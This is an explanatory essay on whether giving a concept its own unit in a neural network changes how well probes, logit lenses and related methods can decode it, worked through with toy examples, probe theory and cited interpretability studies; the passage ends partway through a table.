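# Whether dedicated concept units in neural networks change how decodable those concepts are

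## What it means for a concept to have its own unit

A dedicated concept unit is a single unit of an artificial neural network, or a small fixed block of units, that responds to one named concept and little else. Ordinary training produces some such units, and researchers can also build or train a network to have them. More often, a concept is represented by a pattern across many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts. Whether having its own unit makes a concept easier to decode, or read from the network's internal values, depends on the decoding method, the number of examples available for decoding, and which two things are compared.

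### Activations, units and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list, called the layer's activation vector for that input. Each position in the vector is a unit, so a layer with 1,280 units maps every input to a point in a 1,280-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A person or a rule outside the network labels each input for a concept, for example by marking one text as being about France and another as not. Decoding the concept means predicting that label from the activation vector.

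Suppose a layer has two units, and their activations depend on whether a text is about France and whether it is a question. In one version of the layer, a text about France raises unit 1 by 2, and a question raises unit 2 by 2. A second version rotates both directions by 45 degrees, so that the direction for "is about France" lies on the diagonal between the units' axes.

| Text | France on an axis (unit 1, unit 2) | France on the diagonal (unit 1, unit 2) |
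|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| About France | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| A question | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| A question about France | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |

With France on an axis, unit 1 is a France unit: its value is 2 for every text about France and 0 for every other text. With France on the diagonal, neither unit is a France unit. Unit 1, for example, is 0 both for a question about France and for a text that is neither a question nor about France. The two units together still carry the information, because adding them and dividing by 1.41 gives 2 for every text about France and 0 for every other text.

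A fixed set of weights, one per unit, defines a direction in the activation space. An axis is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero. Researchers search for such weights by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues give each concept $i$ a direction $W_i$, and the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of concept $i$. They treat this as a hypothesis with good support, but it has exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) describes circular features, whose values lie around a loop and so need at least two dimensions. That is one reason to let a "dedicated unit" be a small block.

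### Localised and distributed codes

The layer with France on an axis has a local code for France, and the layer with France on a diagonal has a distributed one. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local when the network has one computing element for each entity, and distributed when each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element helps to represent many entities. They favoured distributed representations largely because these generalise without an added mechanism. For example, if a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change carries over to gorillas to the extent that the two patterns overlap. Neuroscientists had a similar dispute over "grandmother cells". Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, trace the name to a joke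 Jerome Lettvin told around 1969 about a neurosurgeon who deleted concepts from a patient's memory by removing the matching cells. Jerzy Konorski had proposed very similar "gnostic cells" two years earlier.

Local and distributed codes are ends of a scale, and it is hard to say where a given network falls on it. Hinton and his co-authors recognized this difficulty, since many units are active under either code if activity spreads from a local unit to the units for similar things. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland added that a code is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities. In their example, a reading model has one layer of letter units and another of word units, and the letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words.

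Whether a unit "responds to little else" also depends on what else has been tested. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, analysed recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, where some cells had fired for only one person out of roughly 100 people and things shown. In their best fit for the hippocampus, 93% of cells respond to about 0.1% of stimuli. A cell that sparse would usually stay silent throughout a session, and one that responded to a single stimulus might also respond to many others that weren't shown.

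Researchers can do far more testing on artificial networks, but they still choose the list of concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for units tied to single diagnostic codes in hospital records. Knauer and Rodner scored each unit from 0 to 1 by how far its association with one code outweighed its associations with all the others. The highest score was 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no true grandmother cell. They also warned that a shorter list of concepts tends to raise the score.

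Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which a few units represent coloured shapes. One code has a unit for every pair, such as "red circle". Another has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, so a red circle switches on two units. A third, dense code represents 16 coloured shapes with four units, much as four bits can represent 16 numbers. Olah's examples raise a deeper objection to the traditional scale, because he argues that the dense code and the colour-and-shape code are different strategies, while the scale treats the dense code as simply more distributed. The difference matters a lot for decoding. A weighted sum of units recovers "red" from the colour-and-shape code, but no weighted sum isolates most colours or shapes in the dense code. We therefore can't infer much about decodability from the word "distributed"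 alone. France on the diagonal is an example of what Olah calls the trivial case, a localised code that has been rotated.

### Superposition

The rotated France layer had two concepts and two units, so the concepts' directions could be at right angles to each other. A third concept's direction would have to overlap with at least one of them. Storing more concepts than there are units, by giving them overlapping directions, is called superposition. It works better in large layers than the two-unit case suggests, because although a layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

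Overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, others appear faintly present too. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a concept at full strength adds about 0.31 to the reading for each of its neighbours. That error does little harm if the neighbours are rarely present at the same time.

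Superposition therefore predicts units that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such units can also arise without it. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Its neurons respond to a mixture of both because the network computes with $x+y$ and $x-y$, even though it has only two quantities to store in four neurons. The diagonal France layer also has mixed units without superposition, and a rotation puts each of its concepts back on its own axis. No rotation can do this under superposition, because there are more concepts than axes.

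### Where the axes are special

Even though a rotation loses nothing, a concept may still line up with an axis, and the usual reason is an elementwise nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to each unit separately. The most common simple one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If we apply ReLU to the table above, nothing changes when France is on an axis, because no entry is negative. When France is on the diagonal, the question that is not about France moves from (−1.41, 1.41) to (0, 1.41), and the recipe for France now gives 1 for it instead of 0. The rotated layer is no longer equivalent to the original, because ReLU acts only along the axes. Elhage and colleagues call axes of this kind a privileged basis, and use the word "neuron" only for units that have one. They write that a privileged basis encourages concepts to align with units, but that superposition often prevents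 this.

The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no such nonlinearity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that stands for each word or word fragment) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes its input from this sum through a linear map and adds its output back through another. One could therefore rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. As far as the architecture goes, a rotation that moves France from an axis to the diagonal only changes the coordinates used to describe the network.

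The architecture favours no particular axes in the residual stream, but training can. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 units took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappeared in a small model trained with plain gradient descent. These results don't show that the extreme units represent concepts, but they do mean that the architecture is no reason to rule out a France unit in the residual stream, although it is no reason to expect one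 either.

### Having a unit, being decodable, being used

Whether a concept has its own unit, whether someone can decode it, and whether the network uses it are questions that can have different answers, though people easily confuse them.

A concept can be decoded even if it has no unit of its own. In Olah's coloured shapes example, when each pair of colour and shape has one unit, a linear probe can find "red" by adding up the red circle unit, the red square unit and so on. Plaut and McClelland give the example of the retina, which contains all the information needed to recognise an object but cannot support recognition by itself, because later visual areas have to re-represent that information. If every weight leading out of a France unit were zero, the unit would still track France exactly and anyone could decode France from it, but it would have no effect on the output.

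Experiments on these questions compare two things, and what they can show depends on which two.

Some researchers decode a concept from the same network in two ways, for instance from the best single unit and then from all the units together. On the diagonal France layer, a cut-off on one unit classifies at most three of the four kinds of text correctly, while a cut-off on the sum of both units classifies all four correctly. This gap measures how concentrated the code is. It can't be an effect of the concept having its own unit, because the network is identical in both readings. Comparing a concept that has a unit with one that doesn't, inside one network, is hardly a safer way to measure that effect. In the toy model, the concepts that got their own dimension were the most important ones, so the two concepts may well differ in other ways that affect decoding.

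Other experiments perform Lettvin's imagined surgery by comparing a network before and after its unit is removed. This shows an effect of the unit itself on the finished network. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word sits in the connections of a single word unit, and Plaut and McClelland point out that without that unit the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word. But the letter units for t, i, m and e would keep responding, so a decoder reading the letter layer could still identify the word. Removing a unit gives evidence about how the network uses the unit and whether the layer holds the concept anywhere else. It gives little evidence about what would have happened if the unit had never formed, because a network trained without one might have represented the concept in other units.

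That requires networks that differ from the start of training. Elhage and colleagues did something close to this in the residual-stream study, where they trained transformers with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. The special axes of the stream disappeared, and the models predicted text just as well. But the study measured prediction error and the shape of the activations, so whether any concept became harder to decode remains unknown. A more direct test compares two networks with the same data, size and training, except that researchers give one of them dedicated concept units. This can show how having a unit affects decoding if the networks are otherwise matched. Usually they aren't fully matched, because researchers have to add something to create the unit, such as concept labels or an extra term in the training objective. France may be easier to decode from a network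 simply because the network had extra training on it. The fair comparison is with a network that had the same extra training but was not required to represent France in a particular place.

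## How a linear probe reads a dedicated unit and a distributed code

A linear probe can read France from both versions of the layer. Its weights are 1 and 0 when France is on an axis, and 0.71 and 0.71 when it is on the diagonal. Researchers have to estimate these weights from a limited number of labelled examples, so whether the probe reads both versions equally well depends on how they do it.

### From labelled texts to a score

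Probing starts with a set of labelled inputs. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built a set of 11,854 short texts for the concept of ambition. They had a language model write the texts in pairs with a shared sentence structure. In one pair, one person aims to reach a million followers and another needs the followers to see something. A prompted classifier then labelled every text, and they kept only the pairs whose two labels differed. This gave them equal numbers of positive and negative examples and made it harder for a probe to score well using sentence structure alone.

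Next they ran each text through Llama-3-8B, a language model with 4,096 units in each layer's output, and recorded the last token's activation vector at every layer. They put 70% of the texts in a training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in a test set. Researchers fit a probe's weights on the training set, choose its settings using the validation set, and calculate its final score on the test set, which did not influence the probe.

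The probe is usually a logistic regression. For an activation vector $x$, a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, it gives the probability that the concept is present ($y=1$) as

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i)-\alpha R(w)$$

over the training examples. The term $R(w)$ is a penalty on large weights, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. Without any penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit a few hundred training labels perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

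Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly at some cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the diagonal France layer, unit 1 is 1.41 or 0 for the two texts about France and 0 or −1.41 for the other two. Of the four ways to pair a France text with a non-France text, unit 1 ranks three correctly and ties on one, so its AUROC is 0.875, although its best accuracy is 75%.

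The ambition probe reached 91% accuracy at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. But when Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, they got 87% at the embedding layer, before the network had processed the text as a whole. Word choice alone was therefore enough for most of the accuracy, so a high probe score doesn't show that the network computed the concept.

### What a rotation changes

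Suppose a researcher records activations $x$ and replaces each of them with $Mx$, where $M$ is a rotation, such as the one that moves France from an axis to the diagonal. Rotations preserve dot products, so

$$(Mw)\cdot(Mx)=w\cdot x.$$

Every linear probe on the original activations has a counterpart on the rotated activations that gives each example the same score, and vice versa. The best linear probe therefore has the same accuracy and AUROC in both cases.

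A probe fit to 100 examples may be far from the best one, so we also need to know whether the fit finds corresponding weights in the two cases. With an L2 penalty, it does. Rotations also preserve lengths, so $Mw$ has the same sum of squares as $w$, and the fit maximises the same quantity before and after the rotation. Ng (2004) proves this in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, and calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test data leaves its predictions unchanged. He also lists logistic regression without a penalty and support vector machines with most kernels as rotationally invariant. He doesn't name the mean-difference probe, but it is rotationally invariant too, because its weights are the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and those averages rotate with the data.

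An L1 penalty depends on the axes. For a weight vector of length 1, the L1 penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one unit and 64 if the weight is spread equally over 4,096 units, with 1/64 on each. The L2 penalty is 1 in both cases. The L1 penalty also tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which suits a localised code.

Researchers can also use a sparse probe, which has at most $k$ non-zero weights. In the simplest case, $k = 1$, they test each unit separately and keep the one with the best validation score. This is also the first step of the greedy search for useful inputs described in the University of Edinburgh teaching notes *sparsity and L1*.

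These two ways of favouring few units differ once data are plentiful. An L1 penalty discourages the probe from using a distributed code but does not prevent it, and with more examples researchers can weaken the penalty, so that the probe approaches the best linear probe. A limit of $k$ units still applies however many examples they have.

Small choices in fitting can make a method depend on the axes even if it looks rotationally invariant. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting can do this, since it treats the units separately. Training the probe with Adam can too, and Adam may also cause the special axes of the residual stream. An L2-penalised logistic regression has a single optimum, so the choice of algorithm doesn't matter if training reaches it, but researchers often stop after a fixed number of passes through the data.

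### The cost of irrelevant units

If a concept has its own unit, the other units in the layer may be irrelevant to it. Ng showed that the number of training examples needed grows with the number of irrelevant inputs at a rate that depends on the penalty.

His result for L1 is an upper bound on the number of training examples needed. Suppose some weight vector predicts the label well using only $r$ of the $d$ inputs, with no weight above a fixed size. L1-penalised logistic regression, with the penalty strength chosen on held-out data, will then do nearly as well with a number of examples that grows logarithmically in $d$ and polynomially in $r$. The bound is therefore useful for one unit or a small block, but weak for a code that needs weight on every unit.

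Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant method, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether input 1 exceeds a threshold, yet the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to $d$. By known results in learning theory, some problem with a linear boundary in $d$ dimensions takes that many examples. Ng rotates this problem until the direction that determines the label lies on axis 1. Now only one input is relevant, but a rotationally invariant method makes the same predictions as before, so it needs just as many examples.

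He also compared the two penalties in simulations with 100 training examples, one relevant input and up to 1,000 inputs in total. With L1, the error rate stayed low throughout, but with L2 it rose quickly towards 50%, which is chance. L1 also did better with three relevant inputs, and with inputs whose relevance fell off exponentially.

The lower bound is a worst case, however, and many problems with one relevant unit are easier. Ng notes that support vector machines can work well with a huge number of inputs if the gap between the classes is large compared with the overall spread of the data. The strength of a concept unit's signal therefore matters as well as its position.

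### A layer with 4,096 units

A simple model puts numbers on this. Let the label be $y=+1$ when a text is about France and $y=-1$ when it isn't, with both equally common, and let the activation vector be

$$x=y\,m\,u+\text{noise}.$$

Here $u$ is a direction of length 1, $m=2$ is the strength of the signal, and each of the $d=4{,}096$ units has independent standard normal noise. France has a dedicated unit if $u$ is the axis of a single unit, and a code as distributed as possible if $u$ has the same weight, 1/64, on every unit. A probe that uses $u$ itself as its weights would have an accuracy of $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, which is the highest any probe can reach. $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

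Now fit a mean-difference probe to $n$ examples by averaging $y_ix_i$ over them. (With equal classes, this is half the difference between the class means, which points in the same direction.) The result is $mu$ plus leftover noise with variance $1/n$ in each unit. Each unit's share of that noise is small, but over 4,096 units it adds up, and the squared length of the weight vector is about $m^2+d/n$. On a new text about France, the probe's score averages about $m^2$, and its standard deviation is the length of the weight vector. The accuracy is therefore about

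$$\Phi\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2+d/n}}\right).$$

The formula depends on the ratio $d/n$, so a layer twice as large needs twice as many examples for the same accuracy. The direction $u$ does not appear in it, as rotational invariance requires.

The best-single-unit probe does much better when France is on an axis than when it is spread evenly across the units. With 100 examples and France on an axis, the average for the France unit is about 2, give or take 0.1. The averages for the other 4,095 units are noise, and the largest is typically about 0.4, so the probe finds the right unit almost every time. The largest noise value grows slowly with the number of units, so squaring that number would only about double the examples needed, which matches the logarithm in Ng's upper bound. If France is spread evenly, each unit's average is only 2/64 for texts about France and −2/64 for other texts,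 and even the best cut-off on one unit is right only 51% of the time.

| Training examples | Mean difference, any direction | Best single unit, France on an axis | Best single unit, France spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 97.7% | about 51% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 97.7% | about 51% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 97.7% | about 51% |

At 100 examples, the dedicated unit improves decoding by about 26 percentage points with the right probe, but not with the mean difference.

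A probe's accuracy on the distributed code rises only slowly as it is allowed more units. With perfectly estimated weights, it reaches 60% using 64 of the 4,096 units and 84% using 1,024. A single-unit probe can also do poorly on a small dedicated block. If France is spread evenly over a reserved block of 16 units, the best single unit gives 69% accuracy, while all 16 together give 97.7%.

Signal strength can matter more than any of this. Increasing $m$ from 2 to 4 raises the mean-difference probe's accuracy at 100 examples from 72% to 98%, whatever the direction. Extra training on France could strengthen the signal this way, with or without a dedicated unit.

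The model also puts mean-difference probes at a disadvantage because its noise is equal in all directions, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced each layer's 4,096 units to a few principal components, the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and fitted their ambition probes to those. At layer 15, 20 components gave 74% and 80 gave 80%, against 91% for all 4,096 units. These results are not evidence for dedicated units, because a principal component is generally a mixture of every unit in the layer, and a probe with 80 weights on components may still draw on all 4,096 units.

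### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well because the activations carry the concept, or because the probe has enough capacity to memorise which inputs get which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to estimate how much memorisation contributes. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, for each word. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence. A probe can only learn these tags by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

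A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could have got much of its score by memorising words.

Selectivity can also rank two sets of activations differently than accuracy does, which matters for comparisons involving dedicated units. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Most of the difference in selectivity comes from accuracy on the control task, which was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes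 there use it more. But a lower control score doesn't by itself make a concept more decodable, so a comparison of two networks should report both accuracies as well as the difference.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks little like real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal control probe simply memorises the tag for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity gave a misleading ranking of its own method, which reads out a property by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags.

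More recent work often uses the term "control" for something weaker. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomised labels and scored them on the original test labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Any probe should score about that on a balanced test set, whatever its capacity, because memorising random training labels doesn't help it predict the real ones. Hewitt and Liang's version is informative because the random labels carry over to the test set, so a probe that memorises them scores well. High selectivity mainly rules out memorisation, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. A highly selective probe could still be reading something that only correlates with the concept.

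Mean-difference probes have little capacity to memorise, so a different baseline suits them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares them with probes from randomised labels and with random directions. It accounts for the spread of each control because the two differ more in spread than in average. In the 4,096-unit model with 100 examples, both controls average 50%, but the typical deviation is about 1.2 percentage points for random directions and about 2.8 for randomised labels, so a score of 54% would stand out from random directions but not from randomised labels.

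Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) define decodability as selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, a study of how concepts develop during training. They trained linear probes for 12 concepts, from parts of speech to how common a word is, on every layer of two Pythia language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They did this at 19 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

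They compared selectivity with a new measure, Concept Energy. A probe picks out a small number $k$ of directions in the $d$-dimensional activation space ($k = 15$ for their 16 parts of speech). They calculated how sensitive the model's next-token error was to small changes in the activations, then found the share $\pi$ of the total squared sensitivity that lay along those $k$ directions. Random directions would have a share of $k/d$ on average. Concept Energy is $\log_2\!\big(\pi/(k/d)\big)$ for the real probe minus the same quantity for the control probe, so it is positive when the error is more sensitive along the concept's directions than along the control's.

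The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. This order depends a good deal on which Concept Energy milestone is used. When Wang and colleagues instead used the step by which half of the total positive Concept Energy had accumulated, that step came before the steepest rise in selectivity for only 4 of 12 concepts in each model.

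Concept Energy can't show whether a concept has a dedicated unit or is distributed across many. Rotating the activations also rotates the probe's directions and the sensitivities, so the share stays the same. The 15 directions for parts of speech could be 15 units, or 15 patterns over all 1,024 units in a layer of the smaller model.

In the study, selectivity sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. For two concepts about a word's position in the grammatical tree of its sentence, it stayed negative, meaning that probes did better on random word labels than on the real ones. This is possible even if the activations carry some information about the tree. For some numerical concepts, which the researchers scored by $R^2$ (the share of variance that a probe explains), selectivity went above 1, which can only happen if the control probe predicts worse than a constant guess.

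The researchers' choice of fitting procedure also affected the probe's results. A probe for a word's log-frequency had to predict values averaging −6.93, but its offset $b$ could move only about 1.46 during training. In the smaller model, $R^2$ was −2.99 even though the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. When the researchers subtracted the average before fitting, $R^2$ rose to 0.83 and the correlation barely changed. The concept was therefore decodable in both cases, and the low $R^2$ came from the wrong offset. This kind of error can also lower a classifier's accuracy, but not its AUROC.

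### When a nonlinear probe changes the answer

A linear probe needs one direction that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and a combination of concepts may have no such direction even when each concept has its own unit. In the layer with France on one axis and questions on the other, the label "about France or a question, but not both" has positive texts at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and negative ones at (0, 0) and (2, 2). No straight line separates the two groups, even if the layer is rotated. A linear probe therefore can't learn the label, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn it easily. The same is true of most colours in Olah's dense code for coloured shapes.

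When a linear probe fails, the information may therefore still be there. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models that answer questions about images, using simulated traffic scenes that differed in only one respect. The presence of an object was easy to decode, but the direction it was facing often wasn't. They use "not encoded" to mean not linearly encoded. They also found cases where a probe could decode the answer but the model still got the question wrong, so a model may not use a concept even when it is linearly decodable.

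How much a nonlinear probe adds depends on the concept. It added almost nothing for part-of-speech tags in ELMo. For a harder task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, Hewitt and Liang got 89.0% with a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, and 93.9% with a probe with two hidden layers. But the larger probe also did better on the control task, scoring 92.0% against 82.4%. When they chose settings that favoured selectivity, the gap on the real task shrank to 1.8 points. They still concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. That seems right, though the first comparison probably overstated how much.

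Extra probe capacity can also produce new errors. The nonlinear part-of-speech probe often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that the activations did not support.

A nonlinear probe gives no automatic advantage to a dedicated unit either. Ng lists neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant, provided their starting weights are drawn at random with no preferred direction. Such a probe can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but it is no more biased towards the axes than a linear probe is.

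### Which differences each probe can register

In a matched pair of networks where only one has a dedicated France unit, the codes for France could differ in at least three ways. Each probe is sensitive to only some of these differences.

| Probe | France moves from one unit to a pattern over many | France's signal becomes stronger | France no longer has a direction that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
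| All units, with an L2 penalty or the mean difference | No change | Score rises | Score falls |
| All units, with an L1 penalty | Needs more examples | Score rises | Score falls |
| Best $k$ units | Score falls and stays down | Score rises | Score falls |
| Nonlinear, rotationally invariant | No change | Score rises | Score may hold up |

If an L2 probe on all the units does better on the network with the France unit, the networks must differ in something that a rotation would not change, such as the strength of the signal or how much other concepts interfere with it, so the position of France on an axis can't explain the result. If the L2 probes do equally well and only the single-unit probes differ, France is equally available in both networks but more concentrated in one. An L1 probe's accuracy can reflect both effects. Repeating the comparison with more training examples helps separate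 them, because the advantage from concentration should shrink.

A dedicated unit gives an L1 or single-unit probe an advantage, which can be large when labels are scarce. It narrows the search from a continuum of possible directions to 4,096 axes in the example. Researchers who reserved the France unit themselves don't need to search, and could read it at 97.7% accuracy without any training examples. They could do the same if they had instead trained the network to put France along a fixed diagonal direction and recorded the weights.

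## How logit-based methods read a concept

Each row of a language model's output matrix is a direction corresponding to one token in the vocabulary. Logit-based methods use these rows instead of the fitted weights that a probe uses. They can therefore work without labelled examples, but only for a concept whose direction overlaps with some token's row, and researchers have to choose the token.

### From the last activation to the logits

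A language model with $L$ layers predicts the next token from $h_L$, the residual stream after the last layer. It first normalises this vector. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ entries:

$$N(h)=\frac{h}{s(h)},\qquad s(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

A learned scaling of each unit usually follows, but we can treat it as part of the output matrix. The model then takes the dot product of the normalised vector with $v_t$, the output matrix's row for token $t$. The result is the token's logit,

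$$z_t=v_t\cdot N(h_L),$$

and the token's probability is $e^{z_t}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z}$ over all tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a logit is only informative relative to the logits of other tokens. Researchers often report the token's rank for this reason.

LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average across units from every unit. This removes any signal that has the same weight on every unit, like the most distributed code in the 4,096-unit example. A probe on $h_L$ could read such a signal, but the signal would not affect any logit.

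### The two lenses and direct logit attribution

The residual stream has the same number of units after every layer, so researchers can apply the output step early. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this for the activation $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$\text{lens}_t(h_\ell)=v_t\cdot N(h_\ell).$$

Apart from the normalisation, the logit lens for a single token is a linear probe whose weights are the token's row of the unembedding matrix. If the logit of "France" separates texts about France from other texts, a linear probe can do so too, but a probe with other weights may succeed even when the logit doesn't.

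In the 4,096-unit example, suppose the row for "France" has a cosine of $c$ with the direction that carries France. Classifying texts by the sign of the logit then has an accuracy of $\Phi(2c)$. This is 97.7% if the row and the direction point the same way ($c=1$) and 50% if they are at right angles ($c=0$). At $c=0.3$ it is 73%, which is about the mean-difference probe's accuracy with 100 labelled examples.

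Early layers may use different directions from the last layer, and the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) tries to correct for this. It adds a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned}_t(h_\ell)=v_t\cdot N(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Researchers fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones. This correction can make a large difference. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested both lenses on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, using geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". At layer 22, the logit lens ranked the right answer first for 26% of prompts, and the tuned lens for 70%.

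At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output by definition, so researchers can use that layer to check their measurements. On a small Qwen model, Billa found that last-layer accuracy for geography was only 0.2% with the logit lens, against 57.6% with the tuned lens, and attributed the low score to a mismatch in normalisation. But there should be no mismatch at that layer, so a measurement error, such as normalising the vector twice, seems more likely.

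Because the residual stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can split a final logit into contributions. If a unit has activation $a_i$ and adds $a_i o_i$ to the stream, where $o_i$ is its output direction, its direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{a_i\,(o_i\cdot v_t)}{s(h_L)}.$$

The contributions of all components add up to the logit if $s(h_L)$ is held at its actual value. They leave out a unit's effect on what later layers compute. For a France unit in the last activation, $o_i$ is the unit's axis and $o_i\cdot v_t$ is a single entry of the output matrix. Researchers can then see which tokens the unit promotes without running the model on any text.

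| Method | What researchers fit it on | Role of concept labels | Needs a token for the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Scoring only | Yes |
| Tuned lens | Ordinary text | Scoring only | Yes |
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | Scoring only | Yes |
| Linear probe | Labelled activations | Fitting and scoring | No |

Logit-based methods need a token that represents the concept, which seriously restricts what they can read. "France" may be a single token, but a longer name can take several, and a concept such as "this text is a question" has no obvious token. Billa used only prompts whose correct answer was a single token.

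### A concept at right angles to the relevant rows

Suppose a last layer has three units and a vocabulary of three tokens, "France", "Spain" and "the". Texts about France have a signal of 2 in France's direction, other texts have −2, and they are otherwise the same. If this direction lies on the diagonal between units 1 and 2, a text about France might have the activation vector (0, 2.83, 2), and another text would have (−2.83, 0, 2). A probe with weights (0.71, 0.71, 0) scores them 2 and −2, so it separates them perfectly.

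Now let the output rows be (−0.71, 0.71, 0) for "France", (0, 0, 2) for "Spain" and (−1.41, 1.41, 1) for "the". All three are at right angles to France's direction. Both activation vectors have a root mean square of 2, so the model halves them before multiplying them by the rows. For both texts, the logits are 1 for "France", 2 for "Spain" and 3 for "the", and the probability of "France" is 9%, so the logit lens shows no sign of the concept.

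In the next example, France has its own unit, unit 1, with a strong output weight. The activation vectors become (2, 2, 2) and (−2, 2, 2), and the probe's weights become (1, 0, 0), so its scores are still 2 and −2. The row for "France" is now (3, 1, 0), while the rows for "Spain" and "the" are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1), with zero weight on unit 1. The logit of "France" is 4 for the text about France and −2 for the other text. By direct logit attribution, unit 1 contributes $2\times3/2=3$ to the first logit and −3 to the second, and unit 2 contributes 1 to both.

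This step changed both the location of France and its output weight. The table shows the two changes separately, with the value for the text about France listed first.

| France's direction | Output weight to "France" | Probe score | Logit of "France" | Probability of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 | 2, −2 | 1, 1 | 9%, 9% |
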